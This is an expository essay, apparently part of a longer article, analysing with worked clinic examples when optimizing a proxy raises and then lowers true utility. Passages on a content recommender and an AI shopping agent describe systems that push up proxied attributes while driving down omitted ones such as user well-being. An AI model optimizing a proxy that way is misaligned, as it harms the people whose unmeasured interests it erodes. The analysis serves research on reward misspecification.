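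In general, if x units of an attribute require c(x) units of resource, and each unit requires more than the one before, then the amount that p units of resource can produce grows more and more slowly as p increases. Such an attribute therefore has diminishing marginal utility per unit of resource, even if its marginal utility per unit of the attribute is constant.

The conversion also works in reverse. Neth's example with happiness and beauty, where U = x + y and 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, can be turned into a version of the logarithmic clinic. If we let p = 2ˣ and q = 2ʸ, the limit becomes p + q ≤ 20 and true utility becomes log₂ p + log₂ q. This is a clinic with twenty nurse hours, logarithmic utility in both activities, and a rule that each activity must get at least one hour, since x = 0 corresponds to p = 1.

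Changing the units can alter the size of a marginal utility and even whether it diminishes, but not the order in which the world passes through its states or how good each state is, so the peak stays at the same state. A rise-and-fall curve therefore can't by itself show that people's marginal utility diminishes, because rising costs could produce the same curve.

The difference still matters to anyone who wants to change the curve. Suppose the clinic with the crowded consulting room rents a second room, so that every appointment takes one hour again. True utility then rises steadily from 22 to 30, because the only cause of the peak was that longer appointments took more time from home visits. A second room would change nothing in the logarithmic clinic, since the extra appointments are worth less to the patients. A manager could tell the two clinics apart by recording how many hours each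 additional appointment takes.

(The conversion relies on the total cost being a sum of separate costs, one for each attribute. If a phone call takes less time when the nurse has just seen the patient, there is no single amount of resource that belongs to the calls.)

### Sensitivity

Because the units can be chosen freely, marginal utility alone doesn't determine where the peak is. Sensitivity is a better guide because it divides marginal utility by marginal resource cost. If someone counts appointments by the dozen, the marginal utility and marginal cost of a unit both become twelve times as large, so the sensitivity stays the same.

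Suppose an efficient optimizer moves a small amount of resource, dr, from an omitted attribute k to a proxied attribute j. Attribute k falls by dr divided by its marginal cost, which lowers true utility by k's sensitivity times dr. By the same reasoning, the increase in j raises true utility by j's sensitivity times dr. The net change is

dU = (σⱼ − σₖ) dr

where σ stands for sensitivity. True utility rises while the proxied attribute is the more sensitive one, and turns when the two sensitivities are equal. If there is slack, the resource comes from nowhere useful, so the change is just σⱼ dr, which is always positive. In the clinic with the idle hours, the sensitivities are 1 and 2 from beginning to end, and the peak comes when σₖ enters the formula.

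On the circle, each attribute has a marginal utility of 1 at every level, but its sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its amount.

| x (the proxy) | y | Resource in x | Resource in y | Sensitivity of x | Sensitivity of y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.80 | 4 | 96 | 0.250 | 0.051 | 11.80 |
| 4 | 9.17 | 16 | 84 | 0.125 | 0.055 | 13.17 |
| 6 | 8 | 36 | 64 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 14.00 |
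| 7.07 | 7.07 | 50 | 50 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 14.14 |
| 8 | 6 | 64 | 36 | 0.063 | 0.083 | 14.00 |
| 9.17 | 4 | 84 | 16 | 0.055 | 0.125 | 13.17 |
| 9.80 | 2 | 96 | 4 | 0.051 | 0.250 | 11.80 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.050 | no limit | 10.00 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell informally describe sensitivity as how much the human cares about an attribute in the current state. Diminishing marginal utility and rising costs both make sensitivity fall as the attribute grows.

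Falling marginal costs can also cancel diminishing marginal utility. Suppose that U = 2√x + √y, so both attributes have strictly diminishing marginal utility, and that the total cost is √x + √y = 10, so both have falling marginal costs. Let p = √x and q = √y be the resources spent on each attribute. Then U = 2p + q with p + q = 10, as in the linear clinic, so both sensitivities stay constant and true utility rises in a straight line from 12 to 20. Diminishing marginal utility is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a peak, since rising marginal costs can produce a peak without it and falling marginal costs can cancel its effect.

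### The content recommender

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, the content recommender's peak in true utility comes entirely from costs. True utility in that example is the sum of the attributes, so each attribute has a marginal utility of 1 at every level.

Suppose the feed starts with the two proxied attributes, revenue and engagement quality, at 1 each and the two omitted ones, diversity and well-being, at 7 each. The squares then add up to 100, the most the limit allows. If an efficient system raises both proxied attributes equally and lowers both omitted ones equally, the numbers are as follows.

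| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Sensitivity of a proxied attribute | Sensitivity of an omitted attribute | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 6.40 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 0.07 | no limit | 14.1 |

Between the last two rows, diversity and well-being each drop by one unit, but revenue and engagement quality each gain only 0.07. An attribute that is almost gone uses hardly any resources, so removing the rest of it frees hardly any for the others. This explains why true utility falls so quickly in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's graph.

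Limited attention and screen space don't by themselves require squared terms in the limit. If the four attributes had to add up to 16 or less, the same feed would have a true utility of 16 at the start and at every later point, so optimizing the proxy would neither raise nor lower it.

A more natural reading of the squares is that the screen has 100 slots and each attribute is the square root of the number of slots that serve it. The feed starts with 1 slot each for revenue and engagement quality and 49 each for diversity and well-being. At the peak, every attribute has 25 slots, and at the end the two proxied attributes have 50 each. On this reading, the peak depends on assuming that doubling the slots for diverse content doesn't double diversity. That's plausible, but it would need evidence from real feeds.

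The example also fits the general model less well than it seems to. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the cost function is strictly increasing in every attribute, so that lowering an attribute always frees some resources. A square has this property only above zero. Raising an attribute from −3 to −2 lowers its square from 9 to 4, so below zero the cost moves in the wrong direction. At zero itself the marginal cost vanishes, which is why the last row of the table has no finite sensitivity for the omitted attributes. (It also means that the example violates the minimum marginal cost in their Proposition 1, a sufficient condition for a guaranteed loss.)

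None of this affects the peak if zero is the lowest value any attribute can take. It matters if an attribute can be negative, as well-being surely can, since a feed may leave a community worse off than no feed at all. Under the sum of squares, pushing well-being below zero would use resources that could have gone to revenue, so the system would stop at zero however low the floor was, and true utility would end at about 14.1.

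Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that every pair of proxy attributes leads to a loss because the example meets the conditions of their general theorem. Under that theorem, a low enough floor under an omitted attribute makes the final utility arbitrarily low. That doesn't happen here, because the final utility never drops below 14.1. The feed in the table loses utility only because it started at 16. A feed that started with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and with diversity and well-being at 5 would have a true utility of 12 and considerable slack, and optimizing the same proxy would raise its true utility.

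The theorem's conclusion does hold if the cost function keeps increasing below zero. Neth's powers of two are an example, if we drop his requirement that happiness and beauty can't be negative. Lowering beauty from 0 to −10 then frees just enough resources to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32. An optimizer that counts only happiness makes that trade, which lowers true utility to about −5.7. It can keep making similar trades without end.

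## What moves the turning point and sets the size of the fall

In the logarithmic clinic, utility peaks when five of the ten hours go to appointments, because appointments and calls count equally. If one counts for more, the peak's location depends on how much more it counts and on how quickly marginal utility diminishes.

### Weight and curvature

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, use a family of utility functions in which a single number, ρ, sets the curvature:

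u(x) = (x^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ), or ln x if ρ = 1

Marginal utility is then 1/x^ρ, so a 1 per cent increase in the attribute lowers its marginal utility by about ρ per cent. The utility function is a straight line when ρ = 0 and a square root when ρ = 0.5, apart from constants that don't affect the peak.

Suppose both attributes have the same ρ, and let w be the weight of the omitted attribute relative to the proxied one, so that U = u(x) + w·u(y). If w is 1/2, an extra hour of calls is worth half as much as an extra hour of appointments when the clinic provides equal amounts of both. The slope of true utility along the budget line is

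F′(x) = 1/x^ρ − w/(B − x)^ρ

This is zero when x/y = (1/w)^(1/ρ). Since x and y add up to B, the turning point x* is at

x*/B = 1 / (1 + w^(1/ρ))

| Curvature ρ | x/y at the peak if w = 1/2 | x*/B if w = 1/2 | x*/B if w = 1 | x*/B if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

When calls have half the weight of appointments, the bonus keeps helping until calls are so scarce that their unweighted marginal utility is twice that of appointments. With strong curvature (ρ = 2), this happens when the clinic spends only 1.41 times as many hours on appointments as on calls. With weak curvature (ρ = 0.25), marginal utility responds so little to scarcity that the ratio has to reach sixteen. Weaker curvature therefore delays the turning point if the omitted attribute matters less than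 the proxied one.

If the omitted attribute matters more than the rewarded one, weaker curvature makes the turning point come earlier. Adding appointments then raises true utility only while they are much scarcer than calls, and the weaker the curvature, the scarcer they have to be. Suppose a clinic starts with two hours of appointments and eight of calls, with w = 2. At ρ = 1, the bonus helps until appointments reach 3.3 hours. At ρ = 0.5, the clinic starts at its peak. At ρ = 0.25, the peak is at 0.6 hours, so the bonus does harm from the start.

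As ρ approaches zero, the peak moves toward one end of the budget line, where it lies with linear utility. As ρ grows, the peak approaches an even split whatever the weights. The peak is therefore harder to locate under weak curvature for someone unsure of the weights. Raising w from 1/2 to 2 moves the peak from 94 per cent of the budget to 6 per cent at ρ = 0.25, but only from 59 to 41 per cent at ρ = 2.

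When both attributes have the same curvature, the formula gives a fixed share of the budget, so a clinic with twenty hours should stop at twice as many hours of appointments as a clinic with ten. Suppose instead that the curvatures differ, with x hours of appointments worth 2√x and y hours of calls worth ln y. Their marginal utilities, 1/√x and 1/y, are equal when y = √x. With ten hours the peak is at 7.3 hours of appointments, or 73 per cent of the budget. With twenty hours it is at sixteen, or 80 per cent, because the best share for the attribute with the weaker curvature grows with the budget.

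### Several omitted attributes

The same algebra works for any number of attributes. The *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* applies it to dividing a country's consumption among people with different weights. In the best division, each person's share is proportional to their weight raised to the power 1/ρ.

If the proxy contains one attribute and omits k others, all with equal weights, the best share for the proxied attribute is 1/(1 + k). This is a half with one omission and a fifth with four. Omitting more attributes therefore makes true utility peak earlier, even if no single omitted attribute matters more than before.

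However, an optimizer that ignores the omitted attributes may reduce them unevenly. Suppose the clinic also spends time on training, has logarithmic utility in all three activities, and starts with two hours of appointments, four of calls and four of training. If the nurses take equal time from calls and training, true utility rises by 0.15 and peaks at 3.3 hours of appointments. If they take it all from calls, true utility rises by only 0.12 and peaks at three hours of appointments, with training time still above the optimum.

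### The starting split

The starting split determines how much true utility can rise before the peak, but as long as there is no slack, it doesn't affect where the peak is. The next table uses the logarithmic clinic again, with two equally weighted activities.

| Appointments at the start | Calls at the start | Gain up to the peak | Break-even point | Loss from the peak to nine hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
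| 1 | 9 | 1.02 | 9 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.45 | 8 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.17 | 7 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.04 | 6 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | none | 1.02 |

A clinic that starts four hours short of the peak can gain 1.02, about twenty-five times as much as one that starts an hour short. Both then lose the same amount if they go on to nine hours. The better a clinic already divides its time, the less the bonus can add, and the sooner the harm outweighs the benefit.

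This makes it risky to copy a proxy from one place to another. If a badly run clinic introduces the bonus and publishes its results, a well-run clinic that adopts the same bonus can expect a fraction of the gain, but the same loss if it pushes the proxy past the peak.

### A flat peak and a steep fall

Near the peak, the loss grows roughly with the square of the overshoot, d, and the second derivative sets its size:

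loss ≈ ½ × |F″(x*)| × d²

In the clinic example with logarithmic utility, F″ at the peak is −1/25 − 1/25 = −0.08, so the loss d hours past the peak is about 0.04d². At one hour, the formula gives 0.04, which matches the actual loss. At four hours, it gives only 0.64, while the actual loss is 1.02.

The formula underestimates the fall because it treats F″ as constant. The omitted attribute contributes −1/y² to F″, and this term grows rapidly in size as the time spent on calls approaches zero. With nine hours of appointments and one of calls, F″ is about −1.01, more than twelve times its size at the peak. Moving from eight hours of appointments to nine therefore lowers utility by 0.58, about fourteen times as much as moving from five to six.

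Suppose the manager can measure true utility only with a survey whose random error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two surveys then has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The first hour past the peak lowers true utility by less than a third of that standard deviation, so the manager would need about 48 surveys at each split for the drop to equal two standard errors. One survey at each split is enough for the move from eight hours to nine.

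Surveys at four, five and six hours would give similar results, and any of them could easily give the highest reading. The manager would see that the gains had levelled off but couldn't tell whether the peak was still ahead. With one survey at each split, the drop from the peak doesn't reach two standard errors until about seven and a half hours. By then the clinic has lost 0.28, almost two thirds of what it had gained.

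Comparing marginal utilities gives an earlier signal than comparing totals, because total utility barely changes near its peak while the gap between the marginal utilities keeps changing. At six hours of appointments, total utility is barely below its maximum, but an extra hour of calls is already worth one and a half times as much as an extra hour of appointments. A stopping rule can use this gap if someone can estimate the two marginal utilities.

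### How far true utility can fall

With square-root utility, U = √x + √y, the clinic's utility starts at 4.24 with two hours of appointments and eight of calls. It peaks at 4.47 with five hours of each and falls to 3.16 when no hours are left for calls. With logarithmic utility, it falls without limit as the hours for calls approach zero.

Both functions have infinite marginal utility at zero, but the total loss for the square root is finite because its marginal utility grows too slowly near zero to add up to an infinite amount. In general, the loss is bounded exactly when ρ is below 1. Even when it is bounded, much of the loss comes at the very end. In the square-root clinic, giving up the last hour of calls causes almost two thirds of the fall of 1.31.

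A fall with no lower limit can still be modest in practice. In the logarithmic clinic, true utility ends 1.02 below its peak if the process stops with one hour of calls left, 3.23 below if it stops with six minutes and 5.52 below if it stops with 36 seconds. Each tenfold reduction in calls lowers utility by about another 2.3. The size of the fall depends heavily on how close to zero the process can push the time spent on calls.

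Utility has no natural unit, so we express losses in nurse hours to compare this clinic with the square-root clinic. With nine hours of appointments and one of calls, the logarithmic clinic is exactly as well off as it would be with six hours in total, divided in the best way. Its bad split therefore wastes the equivalent of four of its ten nurse hours. The following table gives this loss for two equally weighted activities.

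| Curvature ρ | 6 appointments, 4 calls | 8 appointments, 2 calls | 9 appointments, 1 call | 10 appointments, 0 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 10 |

All column headings are in hours. The peak is at five hours in every row, so the differences between rows come only from curvature. Overshooting by an hour is as bad as losing three minutes of nurse time at ρ = 0.25 and 24 minutes at ρ = 2. Giving up calls altogether is as bad as losing about a fifth of the clinic's resources at ρ = 0.25 and half of them at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1 and above, it is as bad as closing the clinic.

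### A shopping agent with the wrong weights

A proxy that gives an attribute far too little weight does much the same damage as one that omits it. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) includes a model of such errors, which Heitzig developed with Simon Dima.

In the model, an AI agent shops for a household with a fixed budget. The household's utility is the sum of cᵢ ln xᵢ over all goods, where xᵢ is the amount of good i and cᵢ is its value to the household. Because of the logarithms, prices only add a constant to utility, so the agent only needs to choose what share of the budget to spend on each good. The best share is cᵢ/C, where C is the sum of all the values. This is the peak formula at ρ = 1. For example, a good that accounts for a third of the total value should get a third of the budget.

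The agent doesn't know the true values and uses estimates, so it spends in proportion to those. If pᵢ is a good's share of the true value and qᵢ its share of the estimated value, the household's loss is

L = C × Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The sum is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the true and estimated shares, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. It grows without limit if the estimated share of some good approaches zero while the true share doesn't.

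Heitzig and Dima illustrate the model with two goods, A and B, whose true values are 3 and 6. The agent estimates them at 0.2 and 1.2. Both estimates are far too low, but that alone would do no harm, because only their ratio affects what the agent buys. The trouble is that the agent thinks B is worth six times as much as A, when it is worth only twice as much. It spends 1/7 of the budget on A instead of 1/3, and 6/7 on B instead of 2/3. The divergence is

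⅓ ln(7/3) + ⅔ ln(7/9) ≈ 0.115

Multiplying by the total value of 9 gives a loss of about 1.03. The household would lose as much if the agent shopped perfectly with 11 per cent less money.

If the agent began with an even split and gradually moved money to B, the household's utility would rise by 0.51 until B had two thirds of the budget, then fall by 1.03. The agent's estimate of utility would rise throughout. Wrong weights can thus produce the same rise and fall as an omission. Unlike an agent that omits A, however, this one stops when B has 6/7 of the budget, because its objective gives A some weight. If it had estimated A's share of the value at 1 per cent, the loss would have been about 8.1, equivalent to losing 60 per cent of the budget. As the estimate approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

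### Simulated errors

Heitzig and Dima also consider random errors in the estimates. They multiply each true value by a random factor whose logarithm has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. About two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 2.7 of the true value when σ = 1, and within a factor of 20 when σ = 3. They calculate that, for many goods and fairly small errors, the average loss is roughly proportional to σ², so doubling σ roughly quadruples the loss.

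The simulations used many sets of true values, several sets of estimates for each, and 1,000 random ways of dividing the budget. The divisions were ranked by estimated utility, and true utility was averaged at each rank. With σ = 1 there was no downturn. Average true utility was about −50 a fifth of the way up the ranking and about −37 at the top. With σ = 3, it rose until about the 950th place from the bottom, then dropped sharply over the top 50. An agent that always chose the 95th-percentile division would have done better than one that always chose the top one.

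Individual households can still see a downturn at σ = 1, even though the average doesn't. Heitzig and Dima note that for a single household and a single set of estimates, true utility usually doesn't rise steadily with estimated utility. The average over many households can rise all the way because it combines downturns at different places with cases where the estimates happen to be good. The two-good household loses by going past its peak, even if agents with errors of that size do well on average.

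The simulated agents also optimize only weakly, because they choose from a fixed list of random divisions. Heitzig and Dima found a stronger downturn with fewer goods. They suggest that with many goods, nearly all random divisions are mediocre and hardly any come close to the best by either ranking. An agent free to choose any division would get much closer to the maximum of its estimated utility, so downturns may be more common than these simulations suggest.

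### Measured curvature

Economists have tried to measure ρ for income because governments need it to weigh benefits to rich people against benefits to poor people. Layard and colleagues used six surveys, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, that asked people how happy or satisfied they were. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, controlled for age, education, employment and other circumstances, and looked for the ρ that best fitted the relation between income and happiness.

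The six surveys gave values of ρ between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). At ρ = 1.26, an extra dollar is worth about eighteen times as much to someone with an income of $10,000 as to someone with $100,000. With logarithmic utility, it would be worth ten times as much.

If both attributes in the peak formula had this curvature and the omitted one had half the weight of the other, the turning point would be at 63 per cent of the budget. Across the confidence interval, it would lie between 62 and 65 per cent. The uncertainty matters more for the size of the fall. An estimate above 1 implies that the loss has no lower limit, but Layard and colleagues left out the most extreme incomes because they suspected errors or temporary fluctuations. Their estimate therefore provides little evidence about people with almost no income, yet the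 fall is steepest when an attribute has almost gone.

The estimate also assumes that people use the happiness scale evenly, so that going from 4 to 5 is as large an improvement as going from 8 to 9. Layard and colleagues checked for compression at the top of the scale, found a little, and lowered the estimate to 1.24. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 as plausible values and adopts 1.0, the logarithmic case. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* (2024), Kimball, Reck and colleagues asked people to make hypothetical choices and found median curvatures ranging from 0.6 for choices about spending now or later to 13.2 for choices involving altruism. With w = 1/2, that range would put the turning point between 51 and 76 per cent of the budget.

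Curvature also differs when the attributes are different people's wellbeing. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 people in the UK how to weigh improvements in life satisfaction for people who are better or worse off. The median curvature was 0.48, close to that of a square root. With that curvature, driving one person's life satisfaction to zero for the sake of others does great but finite harm.

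Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, doubts that anyone can measure the curvature of income utility objectively. Choices show how a person ranks outcomes, but utility functions with quite different curvature can produce the same ranking. He argues that a person's attitude to gambles doesn't establish the curvature either, because caution about risk may differ from diminishing benefit. Happiness surveys don't infer utility from choices, but they rely on the assumption that everyone uses the scale evenly and in the same way.

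Such a rescaling changes neither the location of the peak nor the loss measured in nurse hours, so Hammitt's objection applies only to the size of a fall measured in units of utility. For example, the product xy ranks the clinic's splits in the same order as ln x + ln y, and under both functions a split of nine and one is equivalent to losing four nurse hours.

To use the peak formula, we need to know the rate at which people would trade one attribute for the other. If the formula's assumptions hold, an extra hour of calls is worth w × (x/y)^ρ extra hours of appointments, where x is the hours of appointments and y is the hours of calls, so asking about two different splits is enough to find w and ρ. Suppose patients say that an extra hour of calls is worth half an hour of appointments when the clinic provides five hours of each, and two hours of appointments when it provides eight hours of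 appointments and two of calls. The first answer gives w = 1/2. The second then gives 4^ρ = 4, so ρ = 1, and the clinic should stop shifting hours from calls to appointments when appointments take up two thirds of the total.

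## Interacting attributes and other shapes of utility

So far, the clinic's true utility has been a sum, which means the value of an hour of calls hasn't depended on the number of appointments. But if patients get little from an appointment that nobody follows up, and calls help only patients whom a nurse has already seen, the product U = xy describes the clinic better than a sum.

Under the product, the marginal utility of calls is x. It doesn't depend on the number of calls, so calls have constant marginal utility, and so do appointments, for the same reason. The function isn't concave either. A clinic that offers nothing has a utility of 0 and one with two hours of each activity has 4, but one halfway between them, with an hour of each, has only 1. Yet true utility still rises and then falls as the nurses move their ten hours from calls to appointments. It is 16 with two hours of appointments,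 25 with five and 0 with ten. An hour of calls becomes more valuable along the way, but only because there are more appointments to follow up.

Beattie and LaFrance (2006), in *The Law of Demand versus Diminishing Marginal Utility*, square this product to persuade economics students that demand curves can slope downward without diminishing marginal utility. With U = x²y², the marginal utility of each good rises as its quantity increases. If the clinic provides eight hours of calls, increasing appointments from two hours to five raises their marginal utility from 256 to 640. A consumer with this utility function still spends half their income on each good, as they would if any other positive number replaced both 2s. The peak therefore stays at five hours, half of the clinic's budget.

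### Ranking and scale

These functions peak at the same split because they rank the clinic's splits in the same order. Where the peak falls depends on the *marginal rate of substitution*, the number of hours of calls that patients could lose for one more hour of appointments and be equally well off. McGraw Hill's *The marginal rate of substitution* derives that this rate equals the ratio of the two marginal utilities.

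For the product, the ratio of marginal utilities is y/x. Squaring the product multiplies both marginal utilities by 2xy, and taking its logarithm divides both by xy, so neither changes the ratio. At the clinic's start the ratio is 4, which means patients would give up four hours of calls for one more hour of appointments, but on the budget line they have to give up only one. The ratio falls to 1 at five hours of appointments, where it equals the trade-off on the budget line, and to a quarter at eight hours.

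The economist John Hicks wanted to replace diminishing marginal utility with a diminishing marginal rate of substitution, according to the blog post *CHAPTER I -- Section 7* (2015). Suppose somebody keeps adding hours of appointments and cuts just enough hours of calls to leave patients as well off as before. The rate diminishes if each added hour of appointments makes up for fewer hours of calls than the last.

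The more general mathematical term for this is *quasi-concave*. A utility function is quasi-concave if, for any level of utility, the states that reach at least that level form a convex set, which is one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. In *3.4 Quasiconcavity and quasiconvexity*, Osborne compares such a function to the height of a mountain. A mountain that gets steeper towards the top, like a pinched cone, isn't concave, because a straight line from the summit to a point lower down passes through the air above the slope. But its contours on a map are circles, and the ground inside each circle is a convex set, so the mountain is quasi-concave.

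If true utility is quasi-concave, it cannot fall along the budget line and later recover, because some split would then be worse than a split on each side of it. This leaves the same three shapes as strict concavity does, except that each can now have level stretches. Conversely, if true utility increases with every attribute and has one of these shapes on every budget line, whatever the budget and the costs, it must be quasi-concave.

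When true utility is quasi-concave but not concave, a point where the slope is zero is no longer guaranteed to be a peak. Osborne's example x³ is quasi-concave, but it flattens at zero and then rises again. The fall in true utility past the peak is also no longer guaranteed to accelerate. With x²y², going from seven to eight hours of appointments lowers true utility by 185, while going from nine to ten lowers it by only 81.

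| Appointments x | Calls y | ln x + ln y | xy | x²y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 | 16 | 256 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 25 | 625 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 | 16 | 256 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 9 | 81 |
| 10 | 0 | no lower limit | 0 | 0 |

The turning point is at five hours and the break-even point is at eight under all three functions. But a clinic that continues to nine hours loses more utility after the turning point than it gained before it: 2.3 times as much with the logarithms, 1.8 times with the product, and 1.5 times with the product's square.

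Osborne thinks it makes no sense to require a consumer's utility function to be concave, because only the order of the alternatives matters. Order is enough to find the peak, but some decisions also need a scale. Suppose the manager can't control the bonus well, and the clinic is equally likely to end up with five hours of appointments or nine. Under the product, the average utility is 17, which is better than staying at 16. Under the logarithms, it is 2.71, which is worse than staying at 2.77. Both functions rank the splits in the same order, but taking the risk is better only under the product.

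### Attributes that replace each other

Appointments can also make calls less necessary, since a nurse who sees a patient can check the wound in person. Let

U = 50x + 30y − 2x² − 0.25y² − xy

This function is strictly concave, and each attribute has diminishing marginal utility. Because of the last term, each extra hour of appointments lowers the marginal utility of calls by 1.

| Appointments x | Calls y | Marginal utility of x | Marginal utility of y | Slope F′ | True utility |
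|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 34 | 24 | +10 | 300 |
| 4 | 6 | 28 | 23 | +5 | 315 |
| 6 | 4 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 320 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 21 | −5 | 315 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 300 |

Each hour the nurses move from calls to appointments lowers the marginal utility of calls by 0.5, because making calls scarcer raises it by 0.5 but adding an hour of appointments lowers it by 1. True utility still peaks, because the marginal utility of appointments falls six times as fast. If an hour of calls had kept its starting value of 24, the peak would have come after the nurses moved about 5.3 hours instead of six.

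In this clinic, then, each further unit lost from the omitted attribute does less harm than the one before. But the benefit of each new appointment shrinks faster than the harm from each dropped call, so a manager who tracked only the harm might wrongly conclude that the bonus was getting safer.

If the two activities overlap even more, the peak can disappear. When the attributes interact, the second derivative along the budget line has an extra term:

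F″ = Uₓₓ − 2Uₓᵧ + Uᵧᵧ

Here Uₓₓ is the rate at which the marginal utility of x changes as x grows, Uᵧᵧ is the same rate for y, and Uₓᵧ is the rate at which the marginal utility of one attribute changes as the other grows. Diminishing marginal utility makes Uₓₓ and Uᵧᵧ negative. But if Uₓᵧ is negative enough, F″ is positive, and true utility curves upward.

This happens with U = 50(x + y) − x² − y² − 3xy. Each attribute on its own has strictly diminishing marginal utility, and more of either one always helps within the ten hours. Yet true utility is 384 with two hours of appointments, 375 with five and 400 with ten. The even split is the worst, which could happen if the nurses who see patients and the nurses who phone them mostly duplicate each other's work.

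McGraw Hill concludes that diminishing marginal utility is neither sufficient nor necessary for a diminishing marginal rate of substitution, so economists have to assume the latter separately. The claim that strict concavity prevents a second rise therefore requires utility to be strictly concave in all the attributes jointly, not just in each one alone.

### Increasing returns

A valley can also appear without any interaction. Suppose each hour of an activity is worth more than the one before, perhaps because nurses who do the same thing all day get better at it, and let U = x² + y². True utility is then 68 with two hours of appointments, 50 with five and 100 with ten. The marginal utilities, 2x and 2y, are equal at five hours, as in the logarithmic clinic, but here true utility is lowest at that point. Hicks drew the same situation for a consumer, as *CHAPTER I -- Section 7* explains.

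Advice that works for the logarithmic clinic would hurt this one. A manager who tests the bonus by moving one hour sees true utility fall from 68 to 58 and withdraws it, although carrying the bonus through to the end would have raised true utility to 100. A rule requiring three hours of calls a day, which left the logarithmic clinic better off than at the start, would keep this clinic at 58.

The value of the omitted attribute can also shrink as people lose it because of how they perceive losses. In prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky describe people as judging outcomes by gains and losses from a reference point, with each further unit of either mattering less. Lara (2026), in *On Debreu-Koopmans Theorem for Additively Decomposed Quasiconvex Functions with Applications*, works with value functions of this S-shaped kind, in which losses also carry extra weight.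 Suppose patients take the starting split as their reference point, and moving d hours gives them a gain of √d from appointments and a loss of 2√d from calls. The net change is −√d, so the first hour lowers their utility by 1 and the fourth by only 0.27. Patients like these would object most to the first dropped calls, when plenty of calls remain. (Whether true utility should follow such feelings is a further question.)

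### How many attributes can have increasing returns

In 1982, the economists Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans showed that if a utility function is a quasi-concave sum of nonconstant functions, one per attribute, at most one of those functions can fail to be concave. Monteiro restates their theorem this way in *Quasiconcavity and the kernel of a separable utility*.

The product xy has a single peak on every budget line even though neither attribute has diminishing marginal utility. Sums are more restricted. The theorem implies that a sum has no valley on any budget line only if at most one attribute has marginal utility that ever rises. The sum x² + y² fails this condition because both attributes have rising marginal utility.

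Monteiro gives an example of the permitted exception:

U = −e^(−x) + (y + 1)²

The marginal utility of y is 2(y + 1), which grows with y. Suppose a unit of y uses ten times as many resources as a unit of x, the budget is 10, and the process starts with one unit of y and no x. If the proxy omits y, true utility rises from 3.00 to a peak of 3.24 at x ≈ 0.97, then falls to 1.00 when y is gone. Each bit of y the optimizer removes lowers true utility by less than the one before, but the marginal utility of x falls so quickly that true utility still peaks and then declines. If both attributes used the same amount of resources per unit, with the same budget, raising x would lower true utility from the first step.

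Even this exception does not arise when utility is a sum over a continuum, such as all the moments in a period of time. Monteiro proves that such a sum must be concave if it is quasi-concave.

Lara asks what remains true if several of the functions in a sum are merely quasi-concave. Any function that only rises is quasi-concave, so this covers x² as well as the S-shaped functions of prospect theory. Lara's theorem is about minima, but applied to maxima it implies that utility never falls along a straight line towards the state that is best for each attribute separately. In the clinic, that state has ten hours of appointments and ten hours of calls, which would take twenty nurse hours. The theorem doesn't apply to moves along the budget line, where x² + y² still falls and then rises.

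### Attributes that are hard to separate

In all these examples, the nurses can take time from calls and use it for appointments. Critics of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doubt that an optimizer usually has this much freedom. Many things people value occur together in the states of the world that are easy to reach, so it's hard to raise one without raising others. One reason is that an agent changes attributes only through its actions. It has far fewer kinds of action than the world has valued attributes, and each action affects many attributes.

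The logarithmic clinic can show how this protects an omitted attribute. Suppose the nurses always ask about recent wounds during an appointment, and that an hour of appointments therefore provides half as much follow-up as an hour of phone calls. With x hours of appointments, patients get 10 − x hours of follow-up by phone and the equivalent of x/2 hours in person. If follow-up is what matters, and not the calls themselves, true utility is

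F(x) = ln x + ln(10 − x/2)

True utility rises from 2.89 at two hours of appointments to 3.62 at five and 3.91 at ten. It never falls, even though the bonus still pays only for appointments and the phone calls still disappear.

Now suppose that the questions take up a third of each appointment, and the nurses realize that skipping them would let them see 50% more patients. They move from the equivalent of ten hours of appointments and five of follow-up towards fifteen hours of appointments and no follow-up. True utility falls from 3.91 to 3.58 when three hours' worth of follow-up remain, and to 2.64 when one remains. Patients' values haven't changed. The turning point came when the nurses learned to separate appointments from follow-up, which had always gone together.

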